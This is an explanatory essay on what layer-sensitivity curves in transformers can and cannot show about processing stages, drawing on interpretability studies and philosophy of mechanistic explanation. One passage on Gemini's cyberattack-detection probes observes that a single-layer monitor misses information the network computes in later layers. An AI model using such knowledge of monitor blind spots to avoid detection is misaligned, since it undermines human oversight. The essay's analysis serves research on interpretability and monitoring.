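# Inferring stage structure from the shape of layer-sensitivity curves

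## Layer-sensitivity curves and the networks they are measured on

A layer-sensitivity curve plots how much a language model's output changes when researchers interfere with its layers one at a time. The horizontal axis runs from the first layer to the last, and the height at each layer is the size of the change. These curves are widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers often use them to infer where a computation happens, taking a bump over the middle layers as the place where the model looks up a fact and a steep fall as the point where the lookup ends. This reading assumes that the network works in stages, each with its own block of layers, which the architecture allows but does not require.

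### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,304 in the small model Gemma-2-2B), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

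Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP. Attention lets each token position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Write h(l) for the vector entering layer l, a(l) for the output of attention and m(l) for the output of the MLP. The update, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set it out, is then

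h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The MLP takes h(l) + a(l) as input, so its input includes the attention output from the same layer. Both sublayers rescale their input before using it. The whole layer contributes h(l+1) − h(l). The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. Researchers say a layer "reads" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

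Applying the update three times shows what the addition does:

h(3) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2)

Layer 3 receives the sum of the original token vector and everything layers 0, 1 and 2 wrote. It can read layer 0's output directly, because each sublayer reads the stream through a linear projection, which can pick out the directions in which layer 0 wrote and ignore the rest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The product, called virtual weights, describes how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

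A transformer therefore differs from an assembly line, where each station gets only what the previous one passed along, so the order of stations fixes the order of operations. Training may well produce something like that inside a transformer, but the architecture allows many alternatives. A layer can also affect the answer in two ways. It can change the final logits directly, since the unembedding acts on the whole sum, or it can write something that changes what later layers compute. An intervention on the layer normally disturbs both.

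### Ways to change a layer, and ways to read one

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest form skips a layer s by setting h(s+1) equal to h(s) and runs the remaining layers as usual. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) score a layer by how much the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rises when that layer is skipped. Other versions keep the layer but replace a component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn that zeros can push a network into states it would not reach in ordinary use, where the resulting damage may reveal little about the component's normal role.

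Activation patching uses two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its internal activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeating this layer by layer gives a curve. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch tests only for information about the landmark. An ablation at the same place would also disrupt anything the layer does for English grammar or for recognising that the sentence states a fact. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether that place is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on it.

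Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and removes nothing. The common method subtracts the average activation on examples without some trait from the average on examples with it, then adds a multiple of the difference at a chosen layer while the model runs. A steering curve plots how well steering works at each layer, which is different from how much the model would lose without that layer.

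Linear probes also yield one number per layer and are easy to confuse with interventions, but they don't change anything in the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from the activations at one layer. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that the model uses it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call software tools, uses probe curves to select a layer and cautions that they "do not measure causal intervention effects".

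The logit lens applies the unembedding to h(l), as though the remaining layers would add nothing, to get a provisional next-token prediction at each depth. These predictions can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often just the input token. The tuned lens introduced in that paper adds a trained correction for each layer.

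*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that probing and steering can produce very different curves across the layers of the same network. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

### A curve for a six-layer model

An imaginary transformer has layers 0 to 5 and receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The output score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and the example ignores normalisation so that the layers' contributions add up. Layers 0, 1, 4 and 5 add 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 to the score. Layer 2 adds 0.3 and also writes a vector that marks the landmark as Italian, which has no direct effect on the score. Layer 3 adds 3.0 if that vector is in the residual stream and nothing otherwise. The intact network scores 5.0.

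Skipping each layer in turn gives the curve, here on its side, with one block for roughly a quarter of a point:

| Layer skipped | Score | Drop | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | ██ |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | █ |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | █████████████ |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | ████████████ |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.6 | ██ |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | ██ |

Skipping layer 2 causes a drop of 3.3 points because it also removes layer 3's contribution. The drops add up to 8.0 points, more than the 5.0 there were to lose, so they can't be read as each layer's share of the answer. The curve still has an obvious hump at layers 2 and 3, which correctly shows where the network recalls the city.

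But a different network has the same curve. Suppose the token vectors start the score at −3.0, because "Paris" is the more common word, and the six layers add 0.5, 0.2, 3.3, 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4, each regardless of what the others wrote. The intact score is again 5.0, and skipping any single layer lowers it by the same amount as before. In this network, layer 3 does not use layer 2's output. All six layers do the same kind of thing, and layers 2 and 3 do it more strongly. Skipping layers 2 and 3 together would distinguish the networks, since the first network would lose 3.3 points and the second 6.3, but the curve only shows the effect of skipping one layer at a time.

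### The shapes and the question

A few shapes recur in layer-sensitivity curves. The table shows an idealised six-layer version of each and how people usually interpret it. Real curves are noisier and cover more layers.

| Shape | Change at layers 0 to 5 | Usual reading as stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 0.2, 0.2, 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | Layer 2 carries out the operation |
| Abrupt step | 2.9, 3.0, 2.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | One stage ends after layer 2 |
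| High plateau | 2.8, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 2.8, 2.9 | One long stage fills the network |
| Low plateau | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | The operation happens elsewhere, or nowhere in particular |
| Two humps | 0.3, 2.7, 0.4, 0.3, 2.8, 0.3 | Two stages with a gap between them |

Each of these shapes appears in published measurements. Abbes and colleagues plot a bypass curve for Qwen3-8B with a dominant spike at layer 0. Csordás and colleagues find a step in Llama 3.1 70B when they skip a layer at earlier tokens and measure the effect on the computations at later ones. Skipping a layer in the first half has a considerable effect, while skipping one in the second half has very little, except for a few layers at the very top. They also cite earlier work in which models tolerated skipping layers anywhere except at the two ends, which gives a low plateau with raised edges. Abbes and colleagues find two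 humps in Mamba-790m, a state-space model rather than a transformer, where skipping does the most harm near the input and near the output. High plateaus are common in curves of editing success, including one discussed below.

The shape of a layer-sensitivity curve depends partly on the method used to measure it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric, or the way the prompt is corrupted, can lead to different interpretability results. Even with the method fixed, the two toy networks show that stage structure does not follow directly from the curve. A curve shows how the output depends on each layer when all the other layers run normally. A processing stage is, roughly, a contiguous block of layers that carries out one identifiable operation and passes the result on. Claiming that a stage exists therefore means claiming that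 a particular operation happens in particular layers, and the curve does not show operations. The question is which shapes, under which interventions, make stages more likely than a computation spread over many layers, and which shapes either arrangement would produce.

### Editing, steering and monitoring at a chosen layer

The answer matters in practice because several techniques, most plainly steering, require choosing a layer. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-8B-Instruct toward conscientious answers at one layer at a time. Steering at early layers barely changed performance, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at other layers made it worse. A common rule of thumb is to steer in the middle. Billa tried this at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B to change answers of "London" to "Paris", and it had no effect. Steering at layer 22 made the model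 continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Some researchers choose a layer from the shape of a curve. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40 because it was in the middle of a plateau of probe accuracy and left half the network to process the change. Given Billa's probe result, such a plateau is weak evidence that steering there will work.

Monitoring raises the same choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a single fixed layer in the middle of the model, and the paper's findings informed probes now running in Gemini. Such a probe can detect only what earlier layers have written and not yet erased, so it will miss any relevant fact about a request that the network works out in later layers.

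Editing experiments give the clearest warning against using a layer-sensitivity curve to choose where to change a model. ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact, alters the weights of one MLP, which its developers chose using causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of patching: the experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the clean activations at one place, and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reduced the results to one curve over layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then tested whether edits worked better at the layers where a fact's curve was high. Edits did not work better there, and at layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding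 the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% presumably comes from the final layer, because average success was nearly flat across the other layers they tried, at above 96% for each. The tracing curves were therefore almost no help in choosing where to change a fact, whatever they revealed about where GPT-J stores it.

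## What a claim about a processing stage commits one to

Someone who reads a hump over layers 2 and 3 as the stage where a model recalls a city makes a claim about the model's parts and what they do. Biologists have made such claims about cells and brains since the nineteenth century, often from similar evidence, and many were wrong. The philosophers of science known as the new mechanists have studied how biologists arrive at these claims and how the claims fail.

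In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations, and the way both are organized. Their example is the heart, which pumps blood only because its chambers contract and relax, and its valves stop backflow, in the right places and at the right times. A list of everything a surgeon could not remove without stopping the heart would include all of these parts but would not explain how the heart pumps. A layer-sensitivity curve is closer to such a list than to an explanation of a mechanism.

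### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) trace mechanistic explanations to two strategies. Decomposition divides a system's activity into a small number of simpler functions, on the assumption that these interact little. Localization then assigns each function to the component that performs it.

Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* gives the example of research on how mammals see edges, which produced both a list of parts and a list of operations. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified the parts by recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys and sorting the cells by the patterns of light they responded to. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth later identified the operations by working out a procedure for finding edges, which is to blur the image and then look for the places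 where brightness changes fastest. They also connected the two lists by showing that a pair of neighbouring cells with opposite responses could carry out one step of the procedure. Someone who plots a layer-sensitivity curve already has a list of parts, because the architecture supplies the layers, but has no list of operations.

Bechtel and Richardson call both strategies heuristics, rules of thumb for searching among more possible explanations than anyone could check. A heuristic saves effort by assuming something about the answer, so it fails in exactly the cases where that assumption is false. Researchers usually can't tell beforehand whether a system's parts interact weakly enough for these strategies to work. They find out by building a model that assumes weak interaction and seeing how well it predicts the behaviour of the whole system. A failure can be more useful than a success,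 because it often reveals an influence that nobody had considered.

Biologists tend to start with direct localization, which assigns a whole activity to one part. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Many researchers thought he had found the area responsible for language in general, as Bechtel (1997) recounts in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, but in 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. This is complex localization, in which each of several parts performs its own operation and passes its output forward to the next. Later work often finds feedback between the parts, and researchers then replace the simple sequence with an integrated system, in which what each part does depends heavily on the others.

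Interpretations of layer-sensitivity curves can also move from direct to complex localization. "Layers 2 and 3 recall the city" is a direct localization. "Layer 2 marks the landmark as Italian and layer 3 uses that to favour Rome" is a complex one, and it is true of the first of the two toy networks with identical curves. A transformer has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones within a single pass, which removes one difficulty, but later layers can still change what they contribute when an earlier layer changes.

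Ablation is what Bechtel and Richardson call an inhibitory study, in which an experimenter stops a part from working and looks for a deficit. They mainly warn against naming the part after the deficit. In an example they take from the psychologist Richard Gregory, a radio hums after somebody removes a resistor. "Hum-suppressor" fits that observation but is a bad description of what a resistor does in a working radio. The same mistake is tempting in excitatory studies, which stimulate a part and look for a surplus. Steering is an excitatory study. In the TopoSteer experiments, steering at layer 15 improved Llama-8B-Instruct's answers, but this does not show that the model normally works out a conscientious answer at that layer.

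### Simon's near-decomposability

Both heuristics require a system that is at least nearly decomposable, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures within each room will nearly even out after a few hours, but differences between rooms will take days to even out. Over a few hours, one can predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms, and over a few days one needs only a single temperature for each room.

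A system is nearly decomposable to the extent that interactions within its subsystems shape the properties of its parts more than interactions between subsystems do. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested comparing the sizes of these two kinds of interaction. Bechtel and Richardson treat the comparison as an estimate of how wrong a model is likely to be if it handles the subsystems separately.

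In a transformer, the layers correspond to Simon's cubicles and the candidate stages to the rooms. The table below gives made-up figures for six layers. Each entry is the direct influence of an earlier layer on a later one, which is the share of the later layer's output that changes if we remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input and keep the rest of that input the same.

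| | To layer 1 | To layer 2 | To layer 3 | To layer 4 | To layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From layer 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From layer 1 | | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From layer 2 | | | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From layer 3 | | | | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| From layer 4 | | | | | 0.90 |

Suppose layers 0 to 2 form one block and layers 3 to 5 another. The six influences within blocks average 0.80 and the nine between blocks average 0.10, a ratio of 8. More than half of the influence between blocks is from layer 2 to layer 3, as one would expect if the first block passes a result to the second. If the same total influence, 5.70, were spread evenly over all fifteen pairs of layers, each pair would have an influence of 0.38. The ratio would then be 1 wherever one drew the boundary, and the network would have no block structure.

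A single-layer curve has too few values to distinguish these two arrangements in general. For six layers, the curve has six values and the matrix has fifteen. The matrix has 325 entries for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and 4,560 for the 96 layers of GPT-3. Filling in the matrix for a real model requires experiments on pairs of layers. The two toy networks with identical curves differ in a single matrix entry, the influence of layer 2 on layer 3.

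The second toy network is also what Bechtel and Richardson, following Wimsatt, call an aggregative system. The whole is the sum of its parts, and reordering the layers would not change the answer. The network is very easy to decompose, but it has no stages, because all six layers do the same kind of thing. A stage therefore needs more than weak interaction with its neighbours.

It is an open question whether to expect near-decomposability in a trained network. Simon argued that evolution favours it, using the example of two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. When a customer interrupts, the one who builds stable subassemblies of ten parts loses little work, while the other has to start the whole watch again. But Richard Levins and Wimsatt pointed out that parts adapt to one another once they are joined, so decomposability can decline over time. Their point seems to apply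 to transformers better than Simon's, since training usually adjusts all the layers together rather than assembling the network from blocks that worked on their own.

Training can nonetheless produce a division of labour. Bechtel cites a 1991 system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto that had to report either the identity or the location of a letter. It contained three separate networks and a fourth that chose between their answers. During training, one network came to handle the location task and another the identity task, without anyone programming that assignment. However, the designers had supplied separate networks, whereas a transformer's layers all read from and write to one residual stream.

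### What a stage has to be

The claim that a contiguous block of layers carries out one operation and passes on the result combines several claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

A description of the operation must cover its input, its output and how the output depends on the input. "Takes a representation of a landmark and writes the city where it stands" does this, and it would be wrong if, for instance, the block wrote only the country. "Important for recalling facts" only restates the experimental result. Bechtel and Richardson add that there is no gain in positing an operation as complex as the activity it was supposed to explain, which rules out "layers 2 and 3 answer the question". The height of a curve at a given layer is a single number, so it cannot supply such a description.

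A stage has to be contiguous, which the mechanists don't require of a component. Bechtel and Richardson stress that a functional unit can be scattered through a system and still count as a component. A few attention heads in layers 5, 11 and 19 might carry out an operation together, and a researcher who found them would have localized the operation without finding a stage. For a stage, the operation must begin at one layer, end at another and occupy the layers in between. Neighbouring layers can matter for unrelated reasons. One might retrieve the name of a city, for example, while the next determines the language of the answer. A hump in the sensitivity curve therefore doesn't by itself show that a single operation spans those layers.

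The internal workings of one block must also make little difference to another. If layers 0 to 2 are a stage, replacing them with other layers that produce the same result would leave layers 3 to 5 working as before. This is a strong requirement in a transformer because layer 5 can read anything that layers 0 and 1 wrote, including intermediate results that only layer 2 should need. Complete isolation would be too strict a standard, and Bechtel requires only "first-order independence", meaning that one can say what each component does even though other components modulate it. Single-layer curves test neither standard, because each point comes from a run in which all the other layers are in place.

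The last requirement is that later layers use the stage's result, or that the unembedding does if the stage is the final one. A sensitivity curve combines a layer's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later layers, so a layer can have a high value even if no later layer uses its output.

A curve directly measures causal relevance, which is how much the output changes when an experimenter alters a given layer in a given way on given prompts. A high value shows that the layer is relevant in this sense. Low values are harder to interpret because later layers sometimes make up for part of the damage. Every requirement for a stage goes beyond relevance, so a researcher who infers a stage from a curve needs further evidence or a further assumption for each requirement.

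### Do complex systems have such parts at all?

Some philosophers think the search for parts with their own operations is often a mistake. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. Mechanists must then either stretch their account to cover these explanations or accept that biology has counterexamples to it.

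As Burnston sets out the reasoning in *Getting over Atomism*, some interactions between parts of the brain are long-range and depend on timing and context, so no part determines by itself what it contributes. The explanation lies instead in the structure and dynamics of the whole network. Burnston also discusses a version of the argument by the philosopher Charles Rathkopf. Researchers have used a property called small-worldness to explain how fast diseases spread. A network has this property when its members form tight clusters and the paths between any two members are short. Small-worldness belongs to the whole network, not to any single person in it.

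If transformers spread a computation across many layers, a hump in the sensitivity curve may mark only the layers whose removal disrupts that computation most. Closing a busy junction can cause jams all over a city, even though the junction doesn't produce the traffic. A sharp peak therefore doesn't prove that the computation is localized in those layers.

Burnston accepts that complex systems have these properties but denies that decomposition therefore fails. On this view, the argument refutes only "atomism", the idea that one can specify what a part does with little reference to the surrounding system and then explain the system from those specifications. Burnston defends a weaker idea, contextualism, which holds that a system decomposes if one can say what each part does in a given context and if the parts differ in how their functions change from one context to another.

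Burnston introduces the idea with MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as representing motion but that also represents depth. Its responses to depth predict how animals judge distance, and electrically stimulating MT alters those judgements. Researchers cannot divide MT into a motion part and a depth part, because 94% of its cells respond to both. They can still say what MT represents in a particular task, and its range of functions differs from that of V4, an area usually associated with colour and form. Burnston states explicitly that this does not show that every system is decomposable.

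Similarly, a flat curve does not prove that localization is absent. Suppose a six-layer network handles six kinds of question and relies mainly on a different layer for each. For any one kind, skipping the crucial layer lowers the score by 3.0 points, and skipping any other layer lowers it by 0.3. Averaging over equal numbers of all six kinds gives a drop of (3.0 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.75 points at every layer, so the curve is flat even though each kind of question has a sharply localized operation.

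In a sequel of the same title, numbered 2.0, Silberstein argues that mechanists who loosen their requirements in this way face a dilemma. If they insist on decomposition and localization, their account is false of many complex biological systems, but if they drop that requirement, mechanistic explanation becomes so broad that it risks being trivial.

Burnston seems right about the logic, since an argument from interaction to the failure of all decomposition needs the atomist assumption. But Silberstein's second horn is a fair warning to anyone who interprets curves, because a researcher who can choose new stages for every prompt can accommodate almost any result. For a contextual stage claim to have content, the researcher has to name the context in advance, such as questions about where landmarks are, and predict that the same division will hold for new prompts of that kind. Burnston similarly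 asks researchers to separate the changes of context that alter a part's function from those that do not. For example, MT represents depth in both still and moving objects, so its depth function stays the same across that change.

### From causal relevance to organization in neural networks

Several philosophers and interpretability researchers have applied this account to artificial networks. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that researchers can explain these networks through decomposition and localization, followed by recomposition, which means building a working model from the parts they have found. The best example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They sorted neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. Simple edge filters fed into detectors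 of short lines, then detectors of longer lines and early curves, and then full curve detectors. The team then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same pattern, and its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

This is much stronger evidence than a sensitivity curve could provide. It includes a description of each operation, the layers where it happens and what the next layers do with the result, and a test of whether the whole scheme works. InceptionV1 is also an easier case because it has no residual stream. The output of an early layer can reach a late one only through the layers in between, which forces some order on the computation that a transformer does not have to follow.

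Layers may also be the wrong parts to start from. Rabiza's other case is an Anthropic study that used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a larger set of patterns, only a few of them active at once. The researchers turned the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns, which a blinded human evaluator found much easier to interpret than the neurons. If one layer can hold thousands of separable contributions, a high point on a curve may combine many operations that merely happen at the same depth.

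Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. The number of patterns a sparse autoencoder yields depends on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, whereas researchers often treat the variation as a failure to find the real patterns. By that standard, a rough division into stages could be good enough for choosing where to place a monitoring probe but too coarse for editing a single fact. Researchers would still have to test whether the division supports successful predictions and interventions.

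Williams and colleagues also think interpretability researchers undervalue behavioural evidence, such as patterns of error that only some algorithms would produce. If a model determines the country before the city, its wrong answers about the Colosseum should tend to be other Italian cities. Such errors would only modestly support that order, since a model that looked up the city in one step might also confuse Rome with Milan.

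Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the process of identifying a mechanism into separate inferences. They start from the principle that every finding depends on how the researchers measured it. The choice of explanatory unit, whether neuron, circuit or something larger, is a hypothesis to test. Researchers must then show that the network uses the information they have found in it. Most interpretations of layer-sensitivity curves go wrong in the next two steps, from causal relevance to causal role and from role to organization.

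Disrupting a component can show that it matters to a behavior without showing what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence a particular song region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden intervention disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself does. Skipping a layer resembles the sudden silencing, because the other layers keep their weights and cannot relearn. They may still partly compensate. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that this happens after attention heads are ablated, to a degree that varies with the input.

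Their remedy is to state the supposed operation and work out what else it predicts. In the first toy network, skipping layer 2 lowers performance by 3.3 points, and at least two accounts fit the sensitivity curve equally well. Layer 2 might pass layer 3 the information that the landmark is Italian, or it might only keep the residual stream within the range of values that layer 3 can handle, much as the resistor keeps the radio from humming. An experimenter could test these accounts by replacing layer 2's output with the one it produces for the Louvre. Layer 3 should then stop favouring Rome on the first account but continue to favour it on the second.

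Hu and colleagues illustrate the step from role to organization with a mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. Each half might maintain the plan alone, both might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

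A single-layer curve only measures the effect of skipping one layer at a time. If two layers back each other up, skipping either one will do little lasting harm, so both will have low values even though the operation depends on having at least one of them.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same across models and conditions. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly stable over training and across model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. Zednik describes a biological parallel, in which Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery used simulated evolution to find neural circuits that would guide a model roundworm towards a chemical source. They obtained 77 successful circuits with different connections, and all responded to the chemical in the same basic way. Two language models might likewise share a stage that occupies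 different layers in each, so a hump that appears at different layers in different models is not in itself evidence against a shared stage.

### When a shape supports a stage

The main rival to a stage is spread-out computation, an operation to which many layers contribute with no contiguous block that carries it out. A curve supports a stage only so far as spread-out computation would make that curve less likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

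likelihood ratio = P(shape if there is a stage) / P(shape if the computation is spread out)

To update the odds that a stage exists, one multiplies the prior odds by the probability of seeing the curve if the stage exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the stage doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stage would produce a hump in the middle layers 60% of the time, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. After a hump is observed, the odds of a stage are 0.6 divided by the probability of a hump without one, so they depend heavily on that second probability.

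| Chance of the hump with a stage | Chance with spread-out computation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a stage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |

A stage would be expected to produce the hump in all three rows, so checking only whether the curve looks like a stage would not distinguish them, even though the curve is worthless as evidence in the first. The conclusion also depends on how probable a stage was beforehand. If that probability was only 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it to 33%.

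Predicting the hump's place before seeing the curve can increase the ratio a great deal. Suppose spread-out computation produces a hump 30% of the time and is equally likely to put it in any of six places. If a researcher has predicted the place from other evidence, the chance of a hump there is 5% under spread-out computation and still 60% under the stage hypothesis, so the ratio is 12. If the researcher instead picks the place after looking at the curve, with no other reason to favour any of the six, the 60% must also be divided equally among them. The chance of a hump where it appeared is then 10% under the stage hypothesis against 5% under spread-out computation, and the ratio is back to 2.

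A second curve changes the odds that a stage exists only if it adds new information. If a researcher plots the same ablations with a slightly different metric, and the hump would reappear whether or not there is a stage, the second curve's likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

The same arithmetic applies to plateaus. If spread-out computation gives a flat curve 40% of the time, and a stage gives one 20% of the time because of averaging or compensation, the likelihood ratio for a stage is 0.5. A flat curve then lowers the probability of a stage from 50% to 33%, which is still far from ruling one out.

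## How the intervention and the measure shape the curve

An experimenter plotting a layer-sensitivity curve must choose what to change in each layer, what to replace it with and how to score the output. Each choice can add or remove a peak, which changes how likely spread-out computation is to look like a stage. The best-documented case is a peak over the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which the researchers who found it took as a sign of where the model recalls facts.

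### The causal-tracing peak

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a statement, then restores clean activations one place at a time. The noise had three times the normal spread of token vectors, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.4%.

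Restoring the residual stream helped most at the last token of the prompt in the last few layers, and at the last token of the subject. The first result is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

To find out which sublayers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP curve peaked at 6.6 points, centred on layer 17, while the attention curve reached only 1.6. Each point on these curves shows the effect of restoring ten consecutive layers, from four before the plotted layer to five after it, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had "generally negligible effects".

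"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token. It did not assign the recall to any one layer, and conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The proposed stage therefore has a definite place in the network, but the layers within it would be interchangeable.

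A further experiment supports the role of the MLPs better than the peak does. The experimenters again restored the residual stream at the subject's last token, but fixed the MLP outputs there at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way made no such difference. Restoring an early layer therefore helps mainly because the MLPs after it receive clean input and produce their normal outputs.

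### The whole stream or one layer's contribution

The residual stream is a running total, so restoring it after layer 15 restores everything that layers 0 to 15 wrote at that token. Restoring one sublayer's output restores only what that sublayer added. The table compares the two interventions in two six-layer networks whose contributions simply add up. It leaves out the token vector's contribution.

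| Network | Restoring each layer's output, layers 0 to 5 | Restoring the stream after layers 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One strong layer | 0.2, 0.2, 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1 |
| Six equal layers | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2 |

A spike in the layers' own contributions becomes a step in the stream curve, and a flat line becomes a ramp. A layer's contribution therefore appears in the stream curve as the rise from the previous layer, not as the curve's height.

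At a subject token, the stream curve must also fall again, because attention eventually copies the relevant information to the last token, and restoring the subject's vector after that no longer helps. The curve is high at the layers where the subject's vector already holds useful information that later layers have not yet used. The peak at layer 15 is therefore compatible with many layers each adding a little information, and the negligible effect of single MLPs suggests something like this.

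### Sliding windows

Restoring several layers together smooths the curve and can change its shape. Suppose that effects add, and that in a 48-layer model, restoring the MLP in layer 20 adds 2.0 logits while restoring any other MLP adds nothing. With the window that Meng and colleagues used, every point from layer 15 to layer 24 includes layer 20, so the curve is a plateau ten layers wide at a height of 2.0 logits rather than a spike at layer 20.

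Suppose instead that the MLPs in layers 15 to 24 each contribute 0.2 logits. The window plotted at layer 19 covers all ten, so its value is 2.0, and the curve falls by 0.2 per layer on either side. Ten equally important layers therefore produce a peak, whereas the single decisive layer produced a plateau.

Windows can also shift peaks near the ends of the network. Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing curves barely predict where edits succeed, varied the window size in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. With ten-layer windows, the curves for many individual facts peaked at layer 5, counting from 1. This is the first layer with a full window; the window at layer 1 contains only five layers. With smaller windows, those peaks moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster near the output moved from layer 24 to layer 28. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also used windows of ten MLP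 or attention outputs in GPT-J, so each full window covered more than a third of the network.

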